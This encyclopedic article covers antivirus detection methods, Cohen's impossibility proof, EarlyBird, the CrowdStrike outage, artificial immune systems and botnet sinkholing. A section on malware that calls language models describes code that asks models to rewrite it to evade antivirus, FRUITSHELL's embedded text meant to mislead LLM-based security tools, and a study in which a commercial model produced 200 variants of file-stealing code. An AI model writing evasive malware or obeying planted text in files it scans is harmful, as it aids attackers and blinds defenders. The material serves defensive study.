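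Defenders who already know of a vulnerability can protect even a worm's first victims by writing a signature that matches any attempt to exploit it, by any worm. Singh and colleagues give the example of Slammer, where a filter could have dropped every message of more than 100 bytes sent to the port the worm used. The flaw had been public for months, so such a filter could have been in place before Slammer existed. It would also have blocked any legitimate message over 100 bytes to that port, and this method does not protect against flaws that defenders don't know about.

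### What the software compares

The simplest check uses a hash, a short number computed from all the bytes of a file. Looking up a hash is quick and almost never flags a harmless file by mistake. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so the check finds only exact copies.

A byte pattern covers only part of a file, so it still matches if other parts change, but not if that part does. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a virus that wrote 1234567 on the first line of every program it infected, to avoid infecting the same program twice. A scanner could stop this virus by refusing to run any program with that first line. The virus's author could then defeat the scanner by changing the line to 123456.

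Virus authors later automated such changes. Polymorphic code encrypts its main part with a new key for each copy, so the bytes on disk differ even though the underlying program is the same. The short routine that decrypts the rest can't be encrypted, so defenders at first wrote signatures for that routine. Virus authors then varied that routine too. Metamorphic code rewrites all of its instructions into different ones with the same effect, so there may be no constant part to match.

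Antivirus firms used emulation to detect polymorphic code. The scanner runs the suspicious file for a short time inside a simulated computer, where it can do no harm. An encrypted virus has to decrypt itself to run, and the scanner can then find the familiar pattern in the simulated memory. Emulation is slower than comparing bytes, and it fails if the program does nothing suspicious in the time allowed. It also doesn't reveal a constant pattern in metamorphic code, so firms had to write small programs that test for more general features.

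Behaviour rules respond to what a program does on the real machine, not to what its code looks like. For instance, a program that receives a message and then sends the same piece of memory on to other computers may well be a worm. Such rules can catch code nobody has seen before, and rewriting the code doesn't help the attacker if the behaviour stays the same. However, a rule can match only once the program is running, and legitimate programs do many of the same things. Backup software reads and encrypts large numbers of files, as ransomware does. Cohen pointed out that even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus.

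The newest method is the machine-learned classifier, a statistical model trained on large collections of malicious and harmless files. It gives each file a score, and the software flags files that score above a threshold. Without an analyst's help, it can recognise a new program that resembles older malware. It is weaker on malware unlike anything in its training data, and an attacker who can test files against it can keep altering a file until its score falls below the threshold.

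Commercial products combine these methods. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the American security company CrowdStrike ships its classifiers with new software releases but sends out behaviour rules separately, because the rules must keep up with attackers. Engineers write the matching criteria, an automatic validator checks them, and the software on each customer's machine compares them with the behaviour of running programs.

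### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen proved that this contest has no final winner. His argument supposes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Let *D* be a program that examines any other program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs.
2. Write a program *P* that contains *D* and begins by running *D* on *P* itself.
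3. If the answer is "virus", *P* stops without infecting anything. If the answer is "not a virus", *P* infects another program.
4. In the first case *P* never infects anything, so the answer "virus" was wrong. In the second case *P* does infect, so the answer "not a virus" was wrong.

*D* therefore misclassifies *P* whatever its output, so no perfect detector can exist. Cohen used the same argument to show that no program can always determine whether two pieces of code are versions of the same virus.

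*P* looks contrived, since real viruses don't usually carry a copy of the scanner. The computer scientist David Evans avoids this feature in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* by adding an infection routine to the end of an arbitrary harmless program. The combined program is a virus if and only if the original program eventually finishes, because the infection routine runs only then. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. More generally, no fixed procedure can predict what every possible program will do.

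Cohen proved that for every detector there is a virus that defeats it, but a different detector might still catch that virus. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) also describes a later, stronger result. There are viruses that no error-free detector can catch in all their forms, because they can change into a form that contains whichever detector the defender is using.

These proofs all concern a detector that must be right about every program. A detector that may make mistakes is easy to write. One that flags every file catches all viruses, and one that blocks every program not on an approved list catches nearly all of them but also blocks much harmless software. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, some scanner can detect it, and he suggested accepting both missed viruses and false positives to catch many viruses. Evans adds that the theorem assumes unlimited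 memory. On a real computer, one could in principle simulate a program until it either finished or returned to an earlier state, though the number of steps would be astronomical.

In practice, then, the theorem matters less to an antivirus firm than the number of mistakes its customers will put up with.

### Why false positives dominate

A false positive is a harmless file that a detector wrongly flags as malicious. Because nearly all files are harmless, even a very low false positive rate produces many false positives. Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 malicious files and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of the flagged files are malicious.

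In general, if a share *p* of files is malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Improving detection hardly helps here, because catching all 100 malicious files would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. As a rule, *f* has to be about as small as *p* before an alarm is worth believing without further checks. If the software deletes every file it flags, the company in the example loses a thousand good files while removing 99 malicious ones.

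### Signatures without an analyst

Automating the analyst's work would save hours but also remove the person who checks for such mistakes. In the 1990s, IBM automated the extraction of signatures from captured file viruses as part of a design modelled on the immune system. Singh and colleagues later built EarlyBird, which extracted worm signatures directly from network traffic, so nobody had to identify a copy of the worm first.

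One detection method relied on two features of worm traffic. Copies of a worm share some content, usually the exploit, and travel from many machines to many others. Ordinary traffic seldom has both features. A mail program, for example, may send the same user name hundreds of times, but always between the same two computers.

EarlyBird computed a short fingerprint for each 40-byte stretch of a message and counted how often each fingerprint appeared. Once a fingerprint had appeared about three times within a minute, the system began counting the different machines that sent and received it. At 30 senders and 30 receivers, it reported the stretch as a signature, which a filter could start using within seconds.

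Processing every stretch would have overloaded the computer, so EarlyBird tracked only the one in 64 whose fingerprint ended in a certain way. This choice depends on the content, so the system tracked the same stretches in every copy of a worm. A worm with *x* bytes of constant content has *x* − 39 stretches of 40 bytes, and the chance that EarlyBird tracked none of them is

(63/64)^(*x* − 39)

Every worm known at the time had at least 400 constant bytes, so the chance of missing one this way was below 0.4 percent.

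The researchers ran EarlyBird for eight months on a part of their campus network with about 5,000 computers. It found Slammer's signature within five seconds. When they lowered the threshold from 30 senders and receivers to two, it took one second but reported more than 1,000 strings in ten minutes, most of them probably harmless. At the higher threshold it reported five or six, two of which belonged to worms. The rest were harmless strings that kept recurring, so the researchers put them on a list of exceptions. Over the months they found more than 2,000 such strings in the standard headers of email and web traffic alone. Without the exceptions, an automatic filter could have blocked much of the web. Popular BitTorrent downloads were harder to exclude, because file sharing also sends the same content among many machines.

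EarlyBird detected every worm outbreak that public security mailing lists reported during those months. It had a signature for the Sasser worm on 1 May 2004, before the antivirus firms did. Two weeks later it caught Kibvu.B, which made only 37 attempts to infect machines on the campus network in the first 40 minutes. The researchers compared recorded traffic with more than 340 known signatures and found no worm that EarlyBird had missed, but they couldn't rule out unknown worms.

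Five seconds is well within the two or three minutes that defenders would have had to block Slammer. But the test was easier than a real outbreak because Slammer was already widespread. In one recording, more than 3,000 machines were sending it. With a new worm, EarlyBird would have to wait until 30 infected machines had contacted the network it was monitoring. The signature would also have to reach filters everywhere else in time. The first victims would still be unprotected, but there would be far fewer than with a handwritten signature.

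Singh and colleagues expected attackers to adapt. A worm that spread slowly enough would never reach the thresholds, and encrypted connections would hide its content. They called metamorphic worms a fundamental problem, because these would have no constant stretch of bytes to find. An attacker could even make filters everywhere block a document that was about to be published, by imitating a worm whose messages contained phrases from it. To limit the damage from such tricks and from ordinary false positives, they suggested first slowing traffic that matched a new signature and blocking it only if it went on spreading.

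### The CrowdStrike failure

A defence can also damage the machines it protects without misjudging any file. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers an update that crashed them. The update contained two new behaviour rules and was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

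The rules were of a type that CrowdStrike had defined with 21 input fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a 21st entry, ran past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault like this brings down the whole computer. That part also loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

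Any of several checks could have prevented the failure. The validator assumed that the machines would supply 21 values, the test rules accepted anything in the last field, and the software didn't check whether an entry existed before reading it. CrowdStrike also did not release the rules in stages. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the update had crashed 8.5 million devices by then. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's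 Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

The faulty update disabled more than a hundred times as many machines as Slammer, which infected at least 75,000. Customers had given CrowdStrike permanent access so that rules could arrive quickly, which meant the update didn't have to find machines or break into them. As with a worm, uniformity increased the damage, because every machine with a recent version of the software had the same flaw.

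CrowdStrike now sends new rules to test machines first and then to increasingly large groups of customers, checking for problems at each stage. Customers can also choose when to receive them. These precautions are sensible, but they bring back some of the delay that automatic distribution had removed. A few hours of testing would matter little against most malware, but a worm as fast as Slammer would finish spreading before the second group received its rules.

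### Malware that rewrites itself with a language model

Germs change through random mutation, while ordinary worms change only when someone edits their code. A polymorphic virus changes its own code using a routine that a person wrote, so a defender who understands the routine knows what kinds of change to expect. Malware that calls a language model while it runs can also change in ways its author never thought of, because the model can write new working code.

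Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware of this kind that Google had found. PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025, poses as an installer and requests code from Google's Gemini model that will evade antivirus software. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite its entire program every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it a rudimentary worm. But it was unfinished when Google first described it. The author had disabled the function that would replace the program's code in those samples, and Google saw no sign that PROMPTFLUX could break into a device or network.

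APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL queries an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for commands that gather documents and system information, then executes whatever the model returns. The program's aim is fixed and only the commands can vary, so the model adds much less than it might. FRUITSHELL, another program in Google's report, doesn't call a language model but contains text intended to mislead security tools that use one.

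Malware that depends on an outside model gives defenders something new to look for. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The malware's developer had been uploading new versions there, probably to see how many antivirus programs would detect them. The malware carried a key for access to Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Even the version that was rewritten every hour had to keep the key and the instructions for the next rewrite in every copy, so a signature could have matched those. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) similarly points out that malware that uses a model to read stolen documents must send them to the model, so hidden markers in the documents could expose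 the theft.

This advantage may not last. Google's report describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and access keys. It uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so its requests would presumably look like the victim's own. Malware that ran its own model would not need to contact a provider.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement so far of how much a model can vary malicious code. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, write a program that finds, encrypts and sends out files, and they collected 200 working versions. For half of these, the model received only the task. For the other half, it also received a record of its earlier versions and an instruction to do something different. On a scale of structural difference from 0 (identical) to 1, the average distance between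 two versions of the part that joins the modules together was 0.085 without the instruction and 0.38 with it. For three of the program's four parts, software that groups similar code left at least 88 percent of the instructed versions ungrouped. Each working version cost between $0.41 and $0.73.

Nevertheless, a single byte-pattern signature matched all 200 versions, because the model had varied the code inside each module but never how the modules connected. However, the experiment prescribed separate modules, and Hortea and colleagues warn that a program written in one piece might lack such a constant part. They could also choose their pattern after seeing all 200 versions, whereas a defender in an outbreak starts with one or two. Every version still searched for files, encrypted them and sent them out, so behaviour rules would have had the same target each time, though the study did not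 test such rules.

Hortea and colleagues also tried seven small models that can run on an ordinary computer. Only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code with any regularity, and it succeeded in 5 percent of attempts at one part of the task. In May 2026, malware that needed reliable rewriting therefore still had to call a larger model on another computer.

Existing antivirus programs fared worse in a smaller test, which covered only three programs. *SecRL-Prune* (2026) reports that 28 of VirusTotal's 63 scanners flagged one malicious program in its original form, but only 12 or 9 did after a language model rewrote it, depending on the model. More than half of the scanners missed the program even before it was rewritten, so part of the weakness is unrelated to AI.

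Defenders can use generated variants too, by training classifiers on them before an attacker releases anything similar. It is not yet clear how well this works. *Phantomware* (October 2026), a study of such training, points out that earlier evaluations used the same rewriting methods to produce both the training and the test variants. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to those methods, and may still fail on variants made by a different one.

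## Artificial immune systems for computers

Signatures and most other antivirus methods depend on somebody having already studied the malicious code or something like it. The body can attack a germ it has never met, and in the early 1990s two research groups tried to give computers the same ability. At the University of New Mexico, Stephanie Forrest and her collaborators wanted a computer to learn what was normal for it and react to everything else. At IBM, Jeffrey Kephart and his colleagues focused more on how the body responds after noticing an intruder, and they set out to automate the work of an antivirus laboratory. Both groups called their designs immune systems for computers, but a defence program modelled on the way a body detects and remembers invaders is now usually called an artificial immune system.

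### Negative selection

T cells are white blood cells that recognise foreign proteins through receptors on their surface. The body makes these receptors more or less at random, so some fit its own proteins. Young T cells mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where those that react to the body's own proteins die. The survivors should react only to foreign proteins. Immunologists call this negative selection.

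Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned it into a method for noticing changes to files:

1. Cut the data to be protected into strings of *l* bits each.
2. Generate a random string of the same length as a candidate detector.
3. Compare the candidate with every normal string. Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent places. If the candidate matches any normal string, discard it.
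4. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
5. From then on, keep comparing the data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so any match means that something has changed.

Suppose the data are 1011 0111 0011 0000 and *r* is 2. The candidate 1000 fails because it agrees with 0000 in three adjacent places. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any of the four strings in two adjacent places, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes the last string to 0100, that string agrees with the detector in its second and third places, and the program reports a change.

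The number of detectors needed depends on *P*, the probability that two random strings match. A run of *r* matching bits can start at the first place, with probability 2^(−*r*). It can also start at any of the next *l* − *r* places if the bit before it differs, with probability 2^(−*r*)/2 for each place. Together these give

*P* ≈ 2^(−*r*) · [(*l* − *r*)/2 + 1]

This is slightly too high, because it counts a pair of strings twice if they share two such runs.

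A set of *N* detectors misses a random new string with probability (1 − *P*)^*N*, or about e^(−*PN*). To keep the miss rate down to *f*, the defender therefore needs

*N* = −ln(*f*) / *P*

detectors. A candidate survives only if it matches none of the *S* normal strings, which has probability (1 − *P*)^*S*. The number of candidates to generate is therefore

*N* / (1 − *P*)^*S*

With strings of 32 bits and an *r* of 8, *P* is about 0.051. Catching 90 percent of random changes takes about 46 detectors, however much data there is to protect. Most of the computation goes into finding those detectors. The program has to generate about 8,300 candidates for 100 normal strings and about 1.5 million for 200 strings, which hold only 800 bytes. The number of candidates doubles with roughly every 13 strings added.

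Forrest and colleagues checked the formulas on random data, with 1,000 trials for each size. Protecting 128 strings took 34,915 candidates on average, close to the predicted 33,561. The 46 detectors caught 84 percent of changes, fewer than the predicted 91 percent.

Real programs took far less computation to protect. One small program supplied with DOS was divided into 655 strings. The formula predicted that finding ten detectors for it with an *r* of 9 would take roughly 100 million candidates, but the experiment needed about 7,300, presumably because programs repeat themselves and random data do not. The virus in this test added 300 bytes, which altered about 76 strings and gave the detectors many chances of a match. Two detectors caught it in 73 percent of trials, and ten caught it every time.

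Making the matching rule stricter as the data grow can also limit the number of candidate detectors the program has to generate. This number is lowest when *P* is about 1/*S*, and for a miss rate of 10 percent the program then generates only about six candidates per normal string. But it also needs 2.3 detectors per normal string, so the detectors take up more room than a copy of the data would. An ordinary hash of the file reveals a change using far fewer resources.

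The advantage of negative selection over a hash is that each machine generates its own random detectors, so an attacker who evades one machine's set still has to evade the others. Forrest and colleagues estimated that if 100 machines had one detector each, the chance that at least one would detect a given change is 98 percent or better. Each machine alone would miss about 95 percent of changes, so this helps the other machines only if the one that detects a change can warn them.

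The method doesn't detect deletions, requires the data to be clean when the detectors are made, and suits only data that seldom change. It would also miss a virus assembled entirely from pieces of the normal program. Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very hard to write, and suggested making it even harder by cutting the data into strings of a different length on each machine.

### Learning what a program normally does

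Files often change for legitimate reasons, so the New Mexico group looked for something more stable to monitor. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) chose system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open or read a file. They monitored programs that run with an administrator's rights, because an intruder who takes over such a program can control the whole machine and because these programs normally do only a few kinds of thing. One of them was sendmail, the mail-routing program through which the Morris worm had entered many machines.

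Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji used a simpler version of the method in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). The monitor slides a window along the list of calls and stores each distinct sequence that appears in it. With a window of three calls, the list open, read, map, map, open, read, map (where "map" makes a file available in memory) gives the stored sequences open-read-map, read-map-map, map-map-open and map-open-read. If the program later makes the same calls but with "map" in sixth place instead of "read", two of the five windows contain sequences not in the store.

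The real window was ten calls long. The researchers sent 112 test messages through sendmail, varying them in every way they thought might matter. The messages produced over 1.5 million calls but only 1,318 different sequences, out of about 10^17 that the calls in use could have formed. Because normal behaviour is so limited, an intruder who makes sendmail do something unusual is likely to produce a sequence that is not in the store.

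The monitor measured an alarm's strength by how many of the ten calls differed from the closest normal sequence. Hofmeyr and colleagues tried five successful attacks on three programs. Four of them produced sequences that differed in five to seven places, while those from the weakest attack sometimes differed in only two. The monitor also detected failed attacks and a fault in which mail accounts kept forwarding a message to one another.

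The researchers measured how often the monitor raised false alarms by recording the printing program on 77 computers at MIT for two weeks. After learning from 700 print jobs, or three to four days of use, the monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. After 1,400 jobs, the rate fell to one a day. Some of these alarms were caused by real faults, such as a print job so large that the disk ran out of space.

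These rates are tentative. Hofmeyr and colleagues had only one attack on the printing program, and they set the alarm threshold just low enough to catch it. The rates are also for one program, and a computer runs many. False alarms from separate monitors add up, but an intruder who has to get past several independent monitors is less likely to evade them all. They therefore preferred a monitor that missed some attacks to one that raised more false alarms.

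The same printing program behaved differently at New Mexico than at MIT. In one comparison the two sites had only 141 sequences in common, 29 percent of MIT's and 40 percent of New Mexico's, yet both sites' monitors detected the attack almost identically. An attack designed to look normal at one site might therefore stand out at another. A worm with fixed instructions cannot adjust to each site, but an intruder who could watch a machine before acting might learn what was normal there.

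Some intrusions leave the sequence of system calls unchanged. Hofmeyr and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password. They expected it to miss timing attacks too, in which the intruder gets hold of a file just before a program restricts access to it.

### Learning the normal traffic of a network

Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, applied negative selection to the traffic of 50 computers in their department. They encoded each new connection as a 49-bit string that recorded the two computers involved and the service used. Over 50 days they logged 2.3 million connections. After they removed some kinds of traffic, 1.5 million connections remained, and these produced only 3,900 different strings.

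Each computer had 100 detectors, and Hofmeyr and Forrest copied much more of the immune system than the 1994 method had:

- A new detector spends four days in training, and the system replaces it if it matches anything during that time.
- After training, a detector raises an alarm only once it has accumulated about ten matches within a limited period.
- A person then has to confirm the alarm. If nobody does, the system deletes the detector, so the same false alarm is less likely to recur.
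- Confirmed detectors compete to become memory detectors, which react to a single match and can live indefinitely.
- Ordinary detectors live for about two weeks, so gaps in the coverage keep moving and the system can follow gradual changes in what is normal.

Each computer also rearranged the bits of every string in its own way, to reduce the problem of what Hofmeyr and Forrest call holes. A hole is an abnormal string that no detector can cover, because any detector that matched it would also match a normal string. Rearranging the bits puts the holes in different places on different computers. This improved detection by up to a factor of three for abnormal traffic that closely resembled normal traffic.

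In simulations, the system detected all seven of the real incidents the researchers had recorded on the network, most of them probes for weak spots. It raised 1.76 false alarms a day with a four-day training period and 15 a day with a half-day period. Memory detectors helped the system catch more of a set of 1,000 abnormal connections, from 25 percent when they first appeared to 75 percent when they appeared again 20 days later.

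The reported false alarm rate is probably too low. The simulation drew its normal traffic at random from the same 3,900 connections throughout, so no user ever did anything new. Hofmeyr and Forrest had also removed the traffic to web and file servers, because these servers constantly receive connections from unfamiliar computers and have no stable pattern of contacts. They accepted that attacks on such servers would go undetected. Code Red later got in through web servers, though its probes of other computers on the same network would probably have caused an alarm. An attacker could also stay below the threshold of ten matches by making unusual connections only rarely, though most worms of the time spread too fast for that.

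### Kephart's design and IBM's digital immune system

Kephart argued in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994) that a computer immune system must do more than distinguish self from non-self. The body can safely attack almost anything unfamiliar, because its chemistry changes little and rejecting a harmless foreign substance rarely hurts it. Computer users install new software constantly, and a false alarm may lead them to delete a program they need, which can do more harm than the virus would. Kephart's system therefore treated an unfamiliar program only as a reason to investigate further.

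If monitoring software detected a suspicious change, the system first scanned for known viruses. If it found none, it tried to get any unknown virus to infect decoy programs, which served no other purpose. It ran, read and copied the decoys because many viruses infect programs that are in use. If a decoy changed, it almost certainly contained a virus, which gave the system a sample.

By comparing several infected decoys, the system could determine how the virus attached itself and which bytes were the same in every copy. It then took candidate signatures of 16 or 24 bytes from the instructions, ignoring stored data because data vary more between copies. To avoid false positives, it estimated how likely each candidate was to appear in ordinary software by counting how often shorter pieces of it occurred in half a gigabyte of clean programs, and picked the one with the lowest estimate. The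 estimates were poor, but they ranked the signatures well, and Kephart reported that the system chose better signatures than typical human experts did.

The system also worked out how to repair infected programs. The body kills an infected cell because it has plenty of others, but a user may have only one copy of a program. Repair was usually possible because most viruses leave their host program working so that users don't notice the infection.

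Finally, Kephart wanted computers to warn one another. An infected machine that detected the virus would send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the signature and the repair instructions. Infected neighbours would pass the signal on, while the others would only store the information and become immune. The warning would follow the virus's path and stop where the virus had not been. This worked very well in theoretical models, especially in sparsely connected networks, but in 1994 it was the one part that nobody had built. Kephart was still looking for safeguards against false kill signals, which could result from mistaken detection or sabotage.

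Other parts were already in use in IBM's laboratory. Over three years, an automatic machine with six decoys had captured more than 2,000 viruses, and the signature program had processed about 1,500. IBM needed one half-time analyst, while some competitors employed a dozen or more. According to *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995), IBM's commercial product already included a neural network trained to recognise infected programs, but the immune system as a whole was still a prototype.

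Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer (1997) reported in *An immune system for cyberspace* that the prototype could produce and deploy a cure within minutes. The analysis usually took less than two minutes for a virus that infected program files, and it took about five for a macro virus, which hides in documents and spreadsheets. IBM expected that a company could update 1,000 computers in less than half an hour, at a time when many users received updates about once a month. Half an hour is also well within the two hours that the later quarantine simulations allowed for stopping a worm like Code Red by its signature, though those simulations assumed that every filter on the Internet received the signature at once.

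According to Bussa, in *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, the American antivirus company Symantec licensed the technology in May 1999 and announced the first commercial product to use it in October 2000. By then the design had become much more centralised. A customer's computer sent a suspicious file to the customer's administrator, who could check it for confidential material before passing it to Symantec. Intermediate servers answered queries about files that Symantec had already examined, so that a large outbreak would not overload its analysis centre. The centre sent the cure back by the same route and referred any file it couldn't handle to a human analyst. The commercial system relied on a central agency for its cures, although Kephart had written in 1994 that humanity could not have survived if it had relied on one to cure every disease.

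The system was built for viruses that infect files. Code Red and Slammer, the fast worms of the next three years, ran only in memory and infected no files, so decoy programs would not have caught them. Slammer also reached half its victims in a little over two minutes, hardly longer than the analysis alone would have taken.

### Objections and replies

Forrest's group was the first to point out how much computation it took to find detectors. By 1996 the group had a faster algorithm. The computation it needed grew only in proportion to the amount of normal data, but still grew exponentially with *r*. In 2005 Thomas Stibor and colleagues argued that this left no good value of *r* for realistic network data. If *r* is small, each detector covers so much that it nearly always matches something normal, and large holes remain. If *r* is large, each detector covers very little and the defender needs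 an enormous number of them. Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor later found an efficient way to work out whether any possible detector would match a string, without generating the detectors. Their method avoided the heavy computation but did not remove the holes.

Stibor and colleagues also questioned the idea of describing normal data by everything that differs from it. A simpler approach is to keep the normal examples and measure how far a new one is from them. In one comparison, they found that a version of negative selection for numerical data needed examples of attacks as well as normal data to become accurate, while a standard statistical method, the one-class support vector machine, learned from normal data alone. The New Mexico group's own work supports this objection. Its system-call monitor stored normal sequences and looked new ones up directly, without negative detectors, and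 it worked on real programs with little more than 1,000 stored sequences. The main remaining argument for negative detectors is that they are easy to divide among many machines, each with a different small set.

Any system that learns normal behaviour has trouble when that behaviour changes. If it learns slowly, every new program or work habit sets off alarms, but if it learns quickly, an attacker can introduce unusual activity gradually until the system accepts it. Hofmeyr and Forrest's short-lived detectors are a compromise, and they work only if attacks are rare compared with normal traffic. If a machine is already infected when training begins, the system will learn the infection as normal.

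A related weakness is mimicry, in which the attacker imitates normal behaviour. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who knew what a system-call monitor accepted could disguise an attack as a sequence of permitted calls. Defenders usually respond by checking more than the order of the calls, such as which files they affect, and by making normal behaviour differ between machines. These measures make mimicry harder but don't rule it out, because every step of a harmful act can be normal on its own.

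Danger theory offered a different way to reduce false alarms. The immunologist Polly Matzinger had proposed in 1994 that the immune system reacts to signs of damage, such as chemicals from dying cells, more than to foreignness. This would explain why the body tolerates food and harmless bacteria. In 2003 Uwe Aickelin and colleagues suggested applying the theory to intrusion detection. A program would raise an alarm only if something unusual coincided with a sign of trouble, such as a sudden rise in memory use or network traffic. Kephart had already argued that the task was to separate what is harmful from what is harmless. In Hofmeyr and Forrest's earlier system, a detector that raised an alarm survived only if a human operator sent a second signal, and they hoped to replace the operator with automatic measurements of damage.

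Requiring signs of damage should reduce false alarms, because most unusual events do no harm. But it also delays detection and depends on choosing the right signs. Slammer's traffic would have triggered such an alarm at once, while a program that quietly copied documents might never do so. Julie Greensmith, Aickelin and Steve Cayzer turned the idea into a working method, the dendritic cell algorithm, named after the cells that collect signs of damage in the body. In 2009 Stibor and colleagues showed that the algorithm combined its signals in the same way as a set of linear classifiers, which add up weighted measurements and compare the total with a threshold. Much simpler programs can do this, so the biology had added little to this part of the method.

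### Which ideas survived

Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, credits the 1994 paper on negative selection with inspiring much later work, but also says it shows how much remains to be done where computer science and immunology meet. Research on the system-call monitor, which Somayaji worked on, has had a more visible practical legacy than negative selection. Later researchers mostly kept the system calls and changed how they modelled them. For example, *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, compares a plain list of sequences with methods that also account for how often each sequence occurs.

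Today, Linux server administrators can use tools that record which system calls a program makes in a trial run and then block all others. These tools are cruder than Forrest's monitor because they ignore the order of the calls, but they limit what an intruder can do even if nobody is watching for alarms.

Monitoring behaviour has also become more attractive now that language models can rewrite malicious code. Programs with different code, like the 200 in the 2026 experiment by Hortea and colleagues, may still behave alike.

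Antivirus companies now routinely use automatic analysis at a central laboratory and distribute the results rapidly. Forrest's proposal that every machine should have different detectors has had much less influence, because identical software is cheaper to test and maintain. That uniformity contributed to the scale of the CrowdStrike failure.

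## Conficker, sinkholes and botnet takedowns

Signatures and artificial immune systems work on the infected machine or its traffic. Defenders can also disable a botnet by cutting off the orders its machines need from their operator. The operator can then no longer use the machines, even though the malware is still on them.

### How infected machines get their orders

A botnet receives orders through its command channel, which may consist of servers, domain names or connections between the infected machines. In the simplest design, every copy of the malware contains the address of one server. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) calls this server the botnet's weakest link, because whoever controls it controls every infected machine. A defender can find the address in a captured copy and ask the hosting company or a court to shut the server down.

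Many botnet operators have their bots find the control server by domain name instead of numerical address. If the operators lose the server, they can point the name at another one. Defenders then have to get the name suspended or redirected, usually through the registry, the organisation that runs all names with a particular ending such as .com or .org.

Some operators avoid relying on a fixed domain name, which they could lose, by putting a formula in the malware that turns the current date into a list of meaningless domain names. Every infected machine computes the same list and tries the names on it. The operator, who also has the formula, registers one of the names whenever there are orders to send. Seizing yesterday's name achieves nothing, but every copy of the malware contains the formula, so defenders who decompile it can compute future lists and register the names first.

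Peer-to-peer botnets can operate without central servers or domain names. Each infected machine keeps a list of others and passes orders or new programs on to them. Because there is nothing central to seize, a defender has to join the network and corrupt the lists so that the machines can no longer contact one another.

With any of these channels, the operator can add a digital signature to each order. (This is unrelated to the signatures that antivirus software looks for.) The malware carries a public key, a number that lets it check whether an order came from the holder of a matching secret key. A defender who captures the channel can then block the operator's orders but can't get the malware to accept new ones.

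### Sinkholing step by step

A sinkhole is a server run by defenders to which they redirect the traffic of infected machines. Against a botnet with computed names, the work goes as follows:

1. Analysts decompile a captured copy and extract the formula.
2. They compute the names for the coming days or months and check whether any already belong to somebody.
3. They register the free names themselves, or ask the registries to reserve them.
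4. They point the names at the sinkhole.
5. Infected machines contact the sinkhole as if it were the operator's server. It records the time and the address each contact came from, and sends no orders.

Sinkhole records show which networks have infected machines, so Internet providers can warn the owners, but they are less reliable for counting the machines. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, a study of Conficker's sinkhole records, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) point out that a German home connection typically got a new IP address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. One infected computer in Germany could look like seven in a week. When a provider puts many customers behind one address, several infected computers can look like one. Address sharing was so common in India that the researchers excluded the country. The sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses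 in 2009, many times any estimate of the number of infected machines.

Sinkholing stops new commands and updates, but it doesn't remove the malware or close the vulnerability it came through. A worm can also keep spreading, because it can do that without commands. The owner of an infected machine usually notices nothing. A command to delete the malware would work only if the infected machines accepted it, and sending one raises legal questions.

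Defenders also have to keep registering the domain names a botnet could use. In November 2008 the hosting company McColo lost its Internet connections, which cut off the control servers of Srizbi, then one of the largest botnets sending spam. Srizbi's machines began looking for new servers at domain names they computed, and the security firm FireEye registered these names before the operators did. According to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought Conficker, this worked for about two weeks. FireEye could not afford to keep registering names, and the operators regained control.

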